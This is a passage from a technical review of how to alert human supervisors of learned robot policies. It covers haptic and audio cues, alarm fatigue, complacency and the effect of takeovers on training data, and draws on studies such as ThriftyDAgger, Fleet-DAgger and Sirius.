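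With the sleeve, people took less time over the second demonstration than with either alternative, and the policy's uncertainty fell further after retraining. They were not significantly better at choosing the right part of the task with the sleeve than with the screen. But people had to look up to read the screen, and they often paused to do so, which left pauses in the demonstration. The larger fall in uncertainty does not establish that the robot then did the task better.

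*Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment that used three signals to show what a robot was uncertain about. Twelve people guided the robot's arm through a mock welding task while the robot indicated whether to attend to its distance from the table's edge, its height or its angle. They received the signals through a screen, through sleeves that each carried all three signals, and through sleeves that each carried one signal at a different place on the arm.

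Participants finished faster with all three signals in every sleeve than with the screen, but their demonstrations improved by about the same amount. Demonstrations improved less when the signals were spread along the arm, because participants had to move their hands to feel them. Eight participants preferred the sleeves with all three signals, four preferred the screen, and none preferred the separated signals.

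These experiments show that a signal at the point of contact can keep people from having to look away. Everyone in them already had their hands on the robot, so it is unclear whether touch would regain the attention of someone who has turned to other work. For a supervisor who steers remotely, the nearest equivalent is a signal in the hand controller. Someone with a second task would need a device on the body, such as a wristband.

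A touch signal should also have few levels. In the same paper's perception tests, people could tell two pressures apart when they differed by about 11 per cent on average, or 16 per cent in a repeat. That would allow roughly eight to ten steps across the sleeve's range, but participants in the repeat spent an average of 25 seconds feeling each pair of pressures. A supervisor with four seconds to respond could probably distinguish only "calm" from "look now". The sleeve also took 0.7 seconds to go from its lowest working pressure to its highest, which shortens the lead time.

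### Urgency, escalation and placement

An alert can be urgent because a failure is likely or because little time is left. The signal should be more urgent when less time is left, since the time left determines how quickly the supervisor must respond. The supervisor needs to look immediately if there is a one-in-ten chance of a jam within four seconds, but can finish a measurement first if there is an even chance of a jam in the next minute. The display can then show how likely the failure is.

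Simmons and colleagues based their levels on danger to the robot instead. Their software combined the robot's condition with the hazards around it to give a priority from 0 to 1:

- above 0.5, the operator heard a short sound, which differed according to whether the priority was rising or falling;
- above 0.9, a high-priority alert sounded;
- above 0.95, an added effect made the alert sound more serious.

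For urgent alerts, the software turned down all other sounds instead of making the alerts louder. It also synchronised alerts that occurred together, because four robots and three hazards could produce twelve at once. The study did not test these levels separately, but turning down other sounds is easy to copy.

An alert can also start with a light and add a sound if the score keeps rising. The light lets a busy supervisor finish what they are doing, and the sound reaches one who has missed the light. Research on driving gives some support for an early warning. Gundappa and colleagues cite one study in which a sound 20 seconds before the takeover request led to faster braking. In another, drivers preferred an explanation 30 seconds before a critical situation and the takeover request 15 seconds before it.

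When a pin is tilted, there are only a few seconds for all of this. If the score jumps shortly before contact, the software should skip the light and sound the tone at once. Escalation helps little with a policy whose score usually jumps this late.

A visual alert has to appear where the supervisor is already looking. For someone watching through a camera, that is the margin of the picture, where Gundappa and colleagues placed their icons to keep the view clear. Lights on the gripper, like those in *REALM*, suit someone watching the arm, but they are of little use to someone working at the next table, who needs a light beside their own work.

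### Silencing an alert without losing control

Once the supervisor has noticed a problem, further sound only distracts. A single button should silence it, but the light should stay on until the robot moves to the next pin. Silencing an alert should never restart a stopped arm, and it should not suppress an alert about the next pin.

Supervisors may learn to press the button without looking at the arm. Placing the button directly below the camera picture makes them more likely to look. Each press also gives the builder a record of how quickly the supervisor responded.

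A loud, sudden sound can make a person flinch. This does little harm to someone reading a gauge, but a supervisor steering a pin into the hole could pass the movement on to the gripper. A vibration in the hand controller could have the same effect. In the driving study, people whose wheel jerked just as they had to steer were not significantly worse at keeping to the lane than the other group, but a lane leaves far more room for error than the hole does.

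Simple precautions include increasing the alert's volume gradually over a few tenths of a second and keeping it only a little louder than the background noise. The sound should stop when the supervisor grips the controller, and any later warning should be visual. The arm should hold still until the grip is steady. The software can then blend in the supervisor's commands gradually, as Zhu and colleagues did when an operator took over a robot hand.

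### A design for a supervisor with a second task

Suppose the supervisor measures finished housings at a table beside the bench and still needs 4 seconds to respond to an alert. The builder keeps the loose and strict thresholds from the earlier worked example and sets up the alerts as follows.

| Event | What the system does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The score passes the loose threshold | An amber light comes on at the edge of the measuring screen | The supervisor will sometimes miss it |
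| The score passes the strict threshold with more than 4 seconds left | Two soft notes sound, and the camera view appears on the same screen with the robot's planned paths | The sound interrupts the measurement and disturbs people nearby |
| The supervisor presses the button below the picture | The notes stop, the light stays on, and the insertion continues unless the supervisor takes over | A press made without looking could let a tilted pin through |
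| Two seconds are left and nobody has responded, or the strict threshold is passed too late for a response | The arm stops above the rim, a wristband vibrates, and a voice names what the software measured | The bench stands idle, and the supervisor has to wear and charge the wristband |
| The supervisor grips the controller | All sound and vibration stop, and the arm holds still before following the person's commands | The correction starts slightly later |

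The light is worth having even if the supervisor often misses it. Suppose they notice half of the 82 cues that the loose threshold adds, and each glance counts half as much as an ordinary interruption. The glances then add about 20 to the total penalty, and catching two of the four extra failures removes 40, so the total falls from 154 with the strict threshold alone to about 134. The soft tone considered earlier would lower the penalty more, but it would also add 82 sounds in less than three hours.

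The spoken message plays after the arm stops because playing it first would take too long. In the drone study, a beep, a pause and a full sentence together lasted 4 to 6 seconds. At the bench, the pin could reach the rim before the sentence ended. Once the arm has stopped, the supervisor has time to listen and look at the picture before acting.

The automatic stop protects the pin, but if the strict threshold's precision of 42 per cent also holds for unanswered alerts, more than half of the stops will interrupt an insertion that would have succeeded. The builder can accept this if restarting takes a few seconds and a jam delays the work by a minute. If restarting is slow, it is better to move the second task closer to the bench so that the supervisor can answer more alerts in time.

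The wristband is the easiest part to leave out, since a second, more insistent sound could replace it in a quiet room. Where people wear ear protection, the wristband should also replace the two soft notes, using one short pulse for "look now" and a longer pattern for "the arm has stopped".

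## How supervisors respond to false alarms and misses

An alert prevents a jam only if the supervisor acts on it, and supervisors change how they respond as they learn how often the alerts are wrong. After many false alarms, they tend to respond slowly or not at all. After misses, they go back to checking for themselves, which protects the pin but takes up the time the alerts were meant to save.

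### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish two responses to an alert system. *Compliance* is the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and *reliance* is the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. A supervisor at the assembly bench complies by looking at the pin when the tone sounds, and relies by carrying on with other work when it doesn't.

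Ideally, compliance would depend only on the share of alerts that are correct, and reliance only on the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 ten-second windows, 42 per cent of the alerts are correct at the strict threshold and 16 per cent at the loose one, while nothing is wrong in more than 99 per cent of the silent windows at both. A supervisor who knew these figures would trust the silence and treat each alert as a reason to check.

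But supervisors notice false alarms more readily than misses. The strict threshold produces a false alarm about every eight and a half minutes and a miss about every 28. Supervisors can recognize a false alarm as soon as they look at the arm, but they may not learn of a miss until someone finds the bent pin. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016) describes two kinds of trust, one damaged by false alarms and the other by misses.

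### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two errors really have separate effects. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while they also watched a gauge. They had to work out whether its reading had left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. The reading did so in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no help, and each of the others had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure:

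- the perfect aid made no errors;
- the false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also spoke in 32 of the 40 normal trials;
- the miss-prone aid announced only 8 of the 40 failures and never gave a false alarm.

Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60 per cent of trials, and participants knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, sensitivity is a standard measure of how well participants told failures apart from normal readings.

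| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Correct alarms accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Correct silences accepted | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |

People did worse at the gauge task with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid. They accepted most of its correct alarms, but took four times as long to do so as people with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35 per cent of its false alarms. People with the miss-prone aid responded at once to its rare alarms and otherwise watched the gauge themselves, so they overlooked only 5 per cent of the failures the aid missed.

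Joystick errors show how much attention users gave the gauge before any alarm. They averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other two groups averaged 98 and 131, although the paper's text seems to swap their figures. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm, but they kept checking it. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

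Dixon and colleagues suggest that obvious errors may lower trust in an aid as a whole, and that frequent alarms may be distracting in themselves. The false-alarm-prone aid gave alarms in 72 trials, and the miss-prone one in 8. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, was consistent with this. When there were many false alarms, pilots looked more at the gauges the aid was monitoring and less at their other tasks.

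Evidence from aircraft cockpits limits how far a builder can generalise from this result. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) found that an air traffic alert system with four false alarms for every miss improved performance, while systems prone to misses made it worse. The gauge experiment also had only about eight people in each group. Its false-alarm-prone aid gave alerts in 80 per cent of normal trials, whereas even the loose threshold at the bench does so in only 10 per cent of the windows where nothing is wrong.

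### Alarm fatigue

People's responses to alarms weaken after many false ones, an effect called *alarm fatigue* or the "cry wolf" effect. In experiments, James Bliss and colleagues found that the share of alarms people answer roughly matches the share that are true. This is a poor strategy for a supervisor who can check the arm in three seconds, because under the earlier cost rule an alert with a 5 per cent chance of being right can be worth checking.

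If supervisors answer 60 per cent of the loose threshold's cues and 90 per cent of the strict one's, the cost in the 1,000-window example becomes 300 for the loose threshold and 182 for the strict one. The strict threshold is then clearly better, although the two nearly tied when supervisors answered every cue. If supervisors answered cues exactly as often as the cues were true, the costs would be about 460 and 320, and the loose threshold would be worse than having no cue, which costs 400.

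These figures assume that an ignored cue still interrupts supervisors and that they ignore correct and false cues equally often. People can be more selective when they have something to check. In the gauge experiment, participants accepted 67 per cent of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid, not far above the 56 per cent that were true, but they accepted far more of the correct alarms than of the false ones. A camera picture shown with the alert could help supervisors do the same.

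Some false alarms reduce trust more than others. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people trusted and relied on an aid less when it made errors on easy targets, even though it performed perfectly on difficult ones. At the bench, an obviously needless alert while the arm passes a clamp in open space could reduce trust more than an alert about a slight tilt that turns out to be harmless. Builders should therefore remove the obviously needless alerts first. But in a luggage-screening study cited in the same paper, people detected threats more accurately when the false alarms were for objects that didn't look like threats, so obvious errors may also keep people engaged.

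Trust can fall even when the alert system hasn't changed. Smith and colleagues had 36 trained military personnel search sonar images for threats over more than 24 hours without sleep. They worked one session without cues while still alert, then three with software that highlighted possible targets and behaved the same way each time. Detection accuracy held steady across those three sessions, but trust in the software fell, and people's confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. A drop in trust at the end of a long shift may be due to tiredness, so the builder should check the alert log before changing the threshold.

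### The 70 per cent estimate

In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid can be worse than none if it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. This figure is a poor minimum standard where failures are rare.

Reliability in this sense counts correct silences as well as correct alerts. In the 1,000-window example, the loose threshold is right in 90 per cent of windows and the strict one in 97 per cent. An alert that never sounded would be useless but right in 98 per cent, because only 20 windows need help. All three easily pass the 70 per cent test. Requiring 70 per cent precision instead would reject both thresholds, although each cuts the cost by more than half when supervisors answer every cue.

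The estimate also combines false alarms and misses into one number. Both aids in the gauge experiment were 60 per cent reliable, but only the false-alarm-prone one made people significantly worse at detecting failures than they were without help. The miss-prone aid still left its users with less attention for the joystick.

Another objection is that people can ignore a bad aid. It does harm mainly when they keep depending on it, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people do depend on aids that are less than about 75 per cent reliable. How much they depend on an aid probably varies with their workload, their training and how well they could do the task alone. The 70 per cent estimate therefore describes how participants behaved in a particular set of experiments, and other supervisors might have a different break-even point.

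The review establishes that a cue can make supervision worse. To find out whether it will at a given bench, the builder needs to know what share of alerts supervisors answer and how many failures they would have noticed without the cue.

### When the supervisor stops watching

If an alert system catches nearly every failure for weeks, the supervisor has little reason to keep watching the arm, and then nobody notices when the policy fails with a low uncertainty score. Researchers call this loss of monitoring *complacency*, and it does harm when the system fails to give a warning. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) distinguishes it from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow incorrect advice.

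In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. A supervisor who measures housings beside the bench has such a competing task. The builder assigned it because the alert made it possible, so telling the supervisor to keep watching as closely as before would be unrealistic.

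The 1,000-window example shows when this loss outweighs the benefit of the alerts. Suppose the cue makes the supervisor stop watching completely. The total cost with the strict threshold is then 154, as in the original calculation. If a supervisor without a cue notices a share n of the failures, the cost is 400 × (1 − n), which is below 154 when n is more than about 62 per cent. Giving such a supervisor a cue would make the results worse, unless the other work they do in the time it frees makes up the difference.

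#### Silent failures in a driving simulator

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied what happens when automation fails without any warning. Forty-eight drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself through a city. On each drive, the automation failed to respond to six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. The drivers had no takeover request to rely on. One group had no display, and the others saw one of three displays projected onto the view ahead:

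- boxes around the objects the car had detected;
- a green line showing its planned path;
- both.

During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both.

Drivers did not take over in 14.5 per cent of the events analysed. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds, although clues to each hazard were visible for at least 8 seconds. Drivers took over later and less often at night and when the hazard was initially hidden. They had practised responding to a silent failure beforehand and experienced six in one drive, so a supervisor who has seen none for a month might do worse. Because no group received alerts, the experiment does not show whether alerts make people complacent.

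The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their situational awareness, compared with no display. The planned path, alone or with the boxes, raised their trust in the automation. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A further analysis linked all three displays to more takeovers through greater awareness, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended.

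The effect on trust suggests that the display of planned paths proposed earlier could reassure the supervisor even when all the networks share a mistake. The display should therefore also mark where the software has located the hole and the pin, so that the supervisor can compare these marks with the camera image. The marks need to be simple, because people in the driving study who had both kinds of information reported less awareness than people who had only the boxes.

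### Showing people in advance where a policy thinks its choice matters

Supervisors could also learn before a shift which situations the policy handles badly. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing them the policy's *critical states*, in which it matters a great deal which action the robot takes. In one version of the method, a state s is critical if

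max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

Here Q(s, a) is the policy's estimate of the long-run reward for taking action a, the maximum and mean are over all possible actions, and t is a threshold. If four actions have values of 10, 3, 2 and 1, the highest is 6 above the mean of 4, so the choice matters. If the values are 10, 10, 9 and 9, the highest is only 0.5 above the mean.

Another version counts a state as critical when the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions, so that the entropy of its choices is low. A cue based on the spread of the policy's actions would not trigger in these states, so showing them to the supervisor could reveal some of the policy's confident mistakes.

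Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to mistakes in the critical states. They gave 72 people one of six descriptions of a policy for the video game Pong. One group learned only that it won 95 per cent of its games. The other five groups saw pictures of critical states, which were either all correct or contained one kind of error:

- an important state was missing;
- a harmless state appeared as critical, in a mild or a more obvious form;
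- the policy chose the wrong action in a state that really was critical.

Participants then looked at six still pictures from the game and said whether they would take control. Seeing a wrong action clearly lowered their trust and led to more takeovers in two of the pictures. Missing and needless critical states had no significant effect on trust and at most a weak effect on takeovers. Almost half of the people who saw only correct critical states still said they would take control in a critical picture that the policy could handle.

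The weak response to a missing state is a serious limitation because a policy that does not recognise a dangerous situation may fail there without warning. To notice that a state is missing, a person has to think of a situation the pictures don't show.

In a second experiment, 60 people compared two policies for driving on a simulated motorway. The policies crashed at similar rates, but the less trained one failed in some simple situations. Participants saw ten critical states from each policy, ten random states, or a one-minute drive. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy. They were also less likely than the other groups to take control in critical situations overall. Participants again responded to still pictures, so the results do not show that people would intervene in time while watching a moving robot.

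The method suits policies trained by reinforcement learning, which can estimate the value of each action. A policy that only imitates demonstrations has no such estimate, so the builder at the bench could instead collect moments when the networks agree closely and show short clips of what the arm does next with steel pins, brass pins and a clamp in the way. The networks may also agree when the choice hardly matters, because the demonstrations were all alike, so someone who knows the task should choose the clips. To make up for missing states, that person should also add situations they consider dangerous.

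### What a false alarm can do to training data

Supervisors' responses also affect the next version of the policy if engineers use takeovers for training. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, present a system called Sirius, in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over when it is doing badly or about to. The software sorts the recorded steps into four classes and gives each class c the weight

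w = (desired share of training data) / (actual share of recorded data)

It raises takeovers to half of the training data and gives the 15 robot actions before each takeover, about two seconds, a weight of zero. The reasoning is that the person stepped in because those actions were poor. With invented shares of recorded data, the weights would be:

| Class | Share of recorded data | Share of training data | Weight |
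|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot acting alone | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Two seconds before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |

If a false alarm sounds while the arm is passing a clamp safely and the supervisor takes over, the software will treat two seconds of good behaviour as poor. Sirius gives those actions a weight of zero, which removes them from training but does not train the policy to avoid them. Thousands of similar steps may remain in the training data.

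The supervisor's actions are a greater concern. In the invented data, each step of a takeover counts about 11 times as much as an ordinary robot step. The extra weight does little harm if the supervisor steers as well as the robot would have. But *Q-OIL* found that people's corrections were often no better than the robot's action, and the same may be true of a supervisor startled by a false alarm. False alarms also tend to recur in the same situation, so the supervisor's errors will not average out. The policy could gradually replace a sound way of passing the clamp with a clumsy one.

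Other training methods penalise states just before or during a takeover, so takeovers after false alarms would push the policy away from good behaviour. As a comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.25 for states during a takeover and −0.25 for states just before one. *MILE* mentions another method that gives a negative reward in states where a person intervenes and zero everywhere else.

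The amount of bad data depends on how often supervisors take over unnecessarily. If they take over after every correct cue and one false alarm in ten, false alarms cause 35 per cent of takeovers at the loose threshold and 12 per cent at the strict one. Liu and colleagues gave their operators no alerts and used one operator for each task, so their results don't show how much these unnecessary takeovers would harm a policy. Removing the special treatment of the moments before takeovers made the policies worse in both of their simulated tasks, so an engineer who switched it off to avoid the bad data would probably also make the policy perform worse.

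Cues can also make the absence of a takeover misleading. *MILE* models people as deciding whether to take over by weighing how much better their own action would be than the one they expect from the robot against the effort of stepping in. If they don't intervene, training treats the robot's action as good enough. That is reasonable for someone who is watching, but a supervisor who is busy measuring a housing hasn't approved anything. If the robot fails without triggering a cue, the training data could include several seconds of bad actions treated as good enough.

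#### Records that limit the harm

The software should store what happened separately from any judgement about whether it was good, so that engineers can change the labels later. For each alert and takeover, it should record:

- the time of the alert, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the policy and the detector;
- the time of the takeover, and whether an alert came before it;
- the actions the policy would have taken while the person was steering;
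- the supervisor's answer to a single question afterwards, "Was this needed?", with the choices yes, no and unsure;
- whether the supervisor was watching the arm, as far as a button press, the camera view or their other work can show.

If the supervisor answers "no", engineers can treat the two seconds before the takeover as ordinary robot behaviour and leave the person's steering out of training. If the answer is "unsure", they can give those two seconds and the steering an ordinary weight, or review the video. They should not count the lack of a takeover as approval when nobody was watching. The supervisor's answer is only an opinion, but it is better evidence than the takeover alone.

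Engineers also need to readjust the two-second window, which Liu and colleagues chose to match their operator's reaction time without a cue. An effective alert prompts the operator to take over earlier, perhaps before the policy has done anything wrong, in which case a fixed window would discard good actions even when the alert was correct. Engineers can use the logged scores and the video to find when the trouble began.

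The same records help when storage is limited. Sirius worked as well or better when it kept only 500 runs and discarded those with the fewest interventions first. Under that rule, frequent false alarms could fill the memory with ordinary runs in which a supervisor took over unnecessarily. Counting only the takeovers that supervisors marked as needed would keep the space for runs in which the policy had difficulty.

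## Studies with real supervisors, and how to test a cue

Even a cue with a good score, a sensible threshold and a clear tone may not help, because supervisors may ignore it or may already notice most failures unaided. Researchers can test this by having people supervise a robot with and without the cue, but few have done so. According to *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, earlier work on robots that request help mainly used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors.

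### Learned alerts for a walking robot

The outdoor study by Jiang, Paris and colleagues comes closest to a full test of a cue. Its twenty participants, most of them novices, supervised Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from a learned alert policy. During all three sessions, they also checked the labels on photographs of detected objects.

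The fixed rule gave an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. The learned alert policy is a neural network that receives the robot's recent speed, movement, progress and alerts, together with maps of nearby obstacles. It has three outputs:

- the long-run value of giving an alert now and of staying silent;
- a prediction, from 0 to 1, of how much progress the robot will make alone;
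- a prediction, from 0 to 1, of how much progress will follow if a person intervenes.

Only the first output determines whether the system gives an alert. The researchers also trained the network to make the two predictions because this helps it learn which features of a situation matter.

Training used 134 recorded runs in simulated tunnels and the following rewards, where Δ is the increase in explored area in square metres.

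| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a step | +1 |
| The explored area does not grow during a step | −1 |
| Alert, intervention, and the area grows | 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) |
| Alert and intervention, but no growth | −1 |
| Alert, no intervention, and the robot stays stuck | +1 |
| Alert, no intervention, but the robot makes progress | −1 |

The formula gives about 6 for a tiny gain, 8.3 for one square metre and 10.9 for five, with a limit of 11, so it hardly distinguishes a gain of 5 square metres from one of 50. It also counts any progress after an intervention as the person's, even if the robot would have made it alone. However, intervention added 7.7 square metres on average in the paired replays described earlier, which suggests that most of this credit is at least partly deserved.

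With simulated expert-like supervisors, exploration covered 232 square metres under the learned policy and 199 under the fixed rule. With novice-like supervisors, it covered 217 and 190. A much simpler method used only the two predictions, alerting the supervisor when predicted solo progress was below 0.2 and predicted progress after help was above 0.2. It reached 219 square metres with expert-like supervisors and 205 with novice-like ones, achieving about 60 per cent of the learned policy's gain over the fixed rule in each case. A builder could reasonably start with this method.

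The outdoor sessions produced these averages:

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to renewed progress | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
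| Rated usefulness of the alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

With the learned alerts, the robot explored 19 per cent more than without alerts and 14 per cent more than with the fixed rule. Workload was lower than in either of the other conditions. These differences were statistically significant, but those in recovery time, trust and perceived usefulness were not. Participants' ratings of usefulness alone would therefore not have shown that the learned alerts worked better than the fixed rule. Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule because its alerts coincided with signs people already understood, such as a robot standing still.

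Explored area is the best evidence for the learned alerts, because two of the other measures favour any system that gives fewer alerts. One is progress per alert, the total explored area divided by the number of alerts, which rose from 50 to 73 square metres. It goes up when alerts become rarer, even if the robot explores no more. Dividing the averages in the table gives 35 square metres per alert for the fixed rule and 63 for the learned policy. (The published figures are higher because they average each person's own ratio.) If the explored area had stayed at 596 square metres, the learned policy would still have reached 56, so about three quarters of the increase from 35 to 63 comes from the smaller number of alerts.

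The success rate has a similar bias. An alert counts as successful if the person intervenes and the robot makes progress before the next alert. Alerts came about every 35 seconds with the fixed rule and every 56 seconds with the learned policy, so the robot had more time to make progress under the learned policy.

Participants said the alerts helped most while they were busy with the photographs, because the alerts reminded them to return to the robot. The study cannot separate the effect of these reminders from the benefit of good timing, since no session had the same number of alerts at random moments. It also did not measure accuracy on the photographs, so participants may have supervised better partly by checking labels less carefully.

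The alerts also relied on the robot's progress and the expected value of help, not on a policy's uncertainty, so the results apply only indirectly to the assembly bench.

### Handing over control during a second task

The 2021 study of ThriftyDAgger by Hoque and colleagues did use a policy learned from demonstrations, but the software handed control to the supervisor instead of offering a cue. It did so when either its novelty score, which is an ensemble variance, or its risk score passed a threshold. The risk score is

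risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the robot will eventually succeed if it takes action a in state s, with a slight discount for slow successes. A separate network learns Q from recorded actions. Its training target is 1 in a state where the robot has reached the goal. In any other state, the target is 0.9999 times the network's own estimate for the next state. Over many updates, the high values spread backwards from the goal to the states that usually lead there.

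The risk score can therefore be high near the end of an insertion if descents from similar positions have often failed, even though the ensemble tends to agree there. The novelty score is also needed, because the risk estimate is unreliable in states unlike its training data.

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the researchers set the budget for requests at 1 per cent of time steps. Novelty triggered a switch in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent, so the total was almost twice the budget.

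After training on this task, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. A policy trained with human-gated interventions succeeded in 57, and removing either the novelty or the risk score reduced ThriftyDAgger's result to 49. ThriftyDAgger's advantage over human-gated training may come partly from more data, not only better timing, because it collected about 4,150 human actions during training, compared with about 1,700 for the human-gated method.

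Hoque and colleagues then had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. Each person tried ThriftyDAgger, two earlier robot-gated methods and human-gated control, in random order. Under the robot-gated methods, participants played a memory game between interventions, turning over cards to find matching pairs. When a robot requested help, a chime sounded and the participant paused the game, switched screens and steered until no robot needed help. Under human-gated control, participants watched all three robots instead of playing the game.

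| Average per session | ThriftyDAgger | LazyDAgger | SafeDAgger | Human-gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks completed | 9.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Card pairs found | 33.0 | 20.9 | 17.7 | – |
| Interventions | 7.9 | 10.0 | 22.1 | 10.6 |
| Robot idle time (steps) | 25.8 | 37.1 | 38.4 | – |

ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80 per cent and the participants' performance in the game by 58 per cent over LazyDAgger, the next best robot-gated method. Participants reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger and human-gated control. They disliked SafeDAgger's repeated requests in very similar situations, and they found it hard to keep track of three robots at once under human-gated control.

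These results show that well-chosen requests can let one person look after several robots and do other work. They are weak evidence about how people respond to a cue, because participants had instructions to answer every chime immediately. They could not ignore a false alarm or decide that the robot would manage. Each robot also waited for the participant after requesting help, so a slow response delayed the work but never broke a part.

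Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues, in *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, compared human-gated and robot-gated control with seven participants, who did a similar card task in both conditions while supervising a simulated robot. The robot searched a maze for tennis balls using a policy learned by trial and error. Under robot-gated control, it sounded an alarm and waited for an instruction whenever it reached one of the 15 per cent of states where its confidence was lowest. The robot found 24.0 balls in two minutes under robot-gated control, compared with 19.3 under human-gated control. Participants also made slightly more card matches under robot-gated control, but that difference was not significant.

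In a preliminary simulation, the policy's actions were adequate in 92 per cent of states. The confidence measure flagged 83 per cent of the inadequate actions and 9 per cent of the adequate ones, so more than half of the flagged states needed no help. Robot-gated control may have worked well despite unnecessary requests for help because participants could answer a request with one key press. Under human-gated control, participants who often checked the robot fell behind on the cards, and those who concentrated on the cards left the robot in trouble for longer.

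In *PATO* (Dass, Pertsch and colleagues, 2022), 16 people used a physical robot arm to collect demonstrations of kitchen tasks. The robot did the familiar parts by itself. It stopped and asked for input when an ensemble of policies disagreed, or when it predicted several different subtasks that could come next. This reduced the operators' mental load and helped them produce demonstrations faster. Recent methods still transfer control instead of cueing. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), for example, calibrated scores for the camera images and the planned movement determine whether the robot or the person is in control.

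### When several robots need one person

ThriftyDAgger put requests in a queue and served them in order of arrival. This can leave a robot in urgent need waiting behind one with a minor problem. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, replaced the queue with a ranking:

1. At every time step, the software gives each robot a priority score.
2. A person who is free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score.
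3. That person stays for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching between robots.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

Their preferred version gives first priority to robots that have stopped and need a physical reset, then to robots whose ensemble variance is above a threshold, and then to those with a high estimated risk of needing a reset. At the start of training, stopped robots get no priority, because people's time is better spent teaching a poor policy than repeatedly resetting the robots.

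Hoque and colleagues judged each method by its *return on human effort*:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Here M is the number of people and N the number of robots. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the preferred ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the supervisors were trained programs, and the model assumes that people understand every robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay. In a physical test with four arms and two people, the ranking did only slightly better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that uncertainty was a poorer guide there because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the policy uncertain where it needs no help.

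A supervisor with several benches may need to help the arms in a different order. Suppose one arm has stopped safely and another is about to insert a pin with a 20 per cent chance of jamming. If help works 90 per cent of the time and a jam wastes 60 seconds, helping the moving arm saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 60 = 10.8 seconds on average. Leaving the stopped arm idle in the meantime loses another six seconds. The supervisor should therefore go to the moving arm first, although the ranking in *Fleet-DAgger* would put the stopped one at the top.

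### Showing confidence to some people and not to others

The most direct test of an uncertainty display would be to show a learned policy's uncertainty to some supervisors, hide it from others, and compare how well they supervise. No published study seems to have done this. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues compared several ways of presenting a learned policy's uncertainty, but their participants were teaching the robot by hand and always received the information in some form. The pilot study by Ramesh and colleagues included a condition without a display, but the display it tested was a bar showing how the surroundings affected the robot, not a learned policy's uncertainty.

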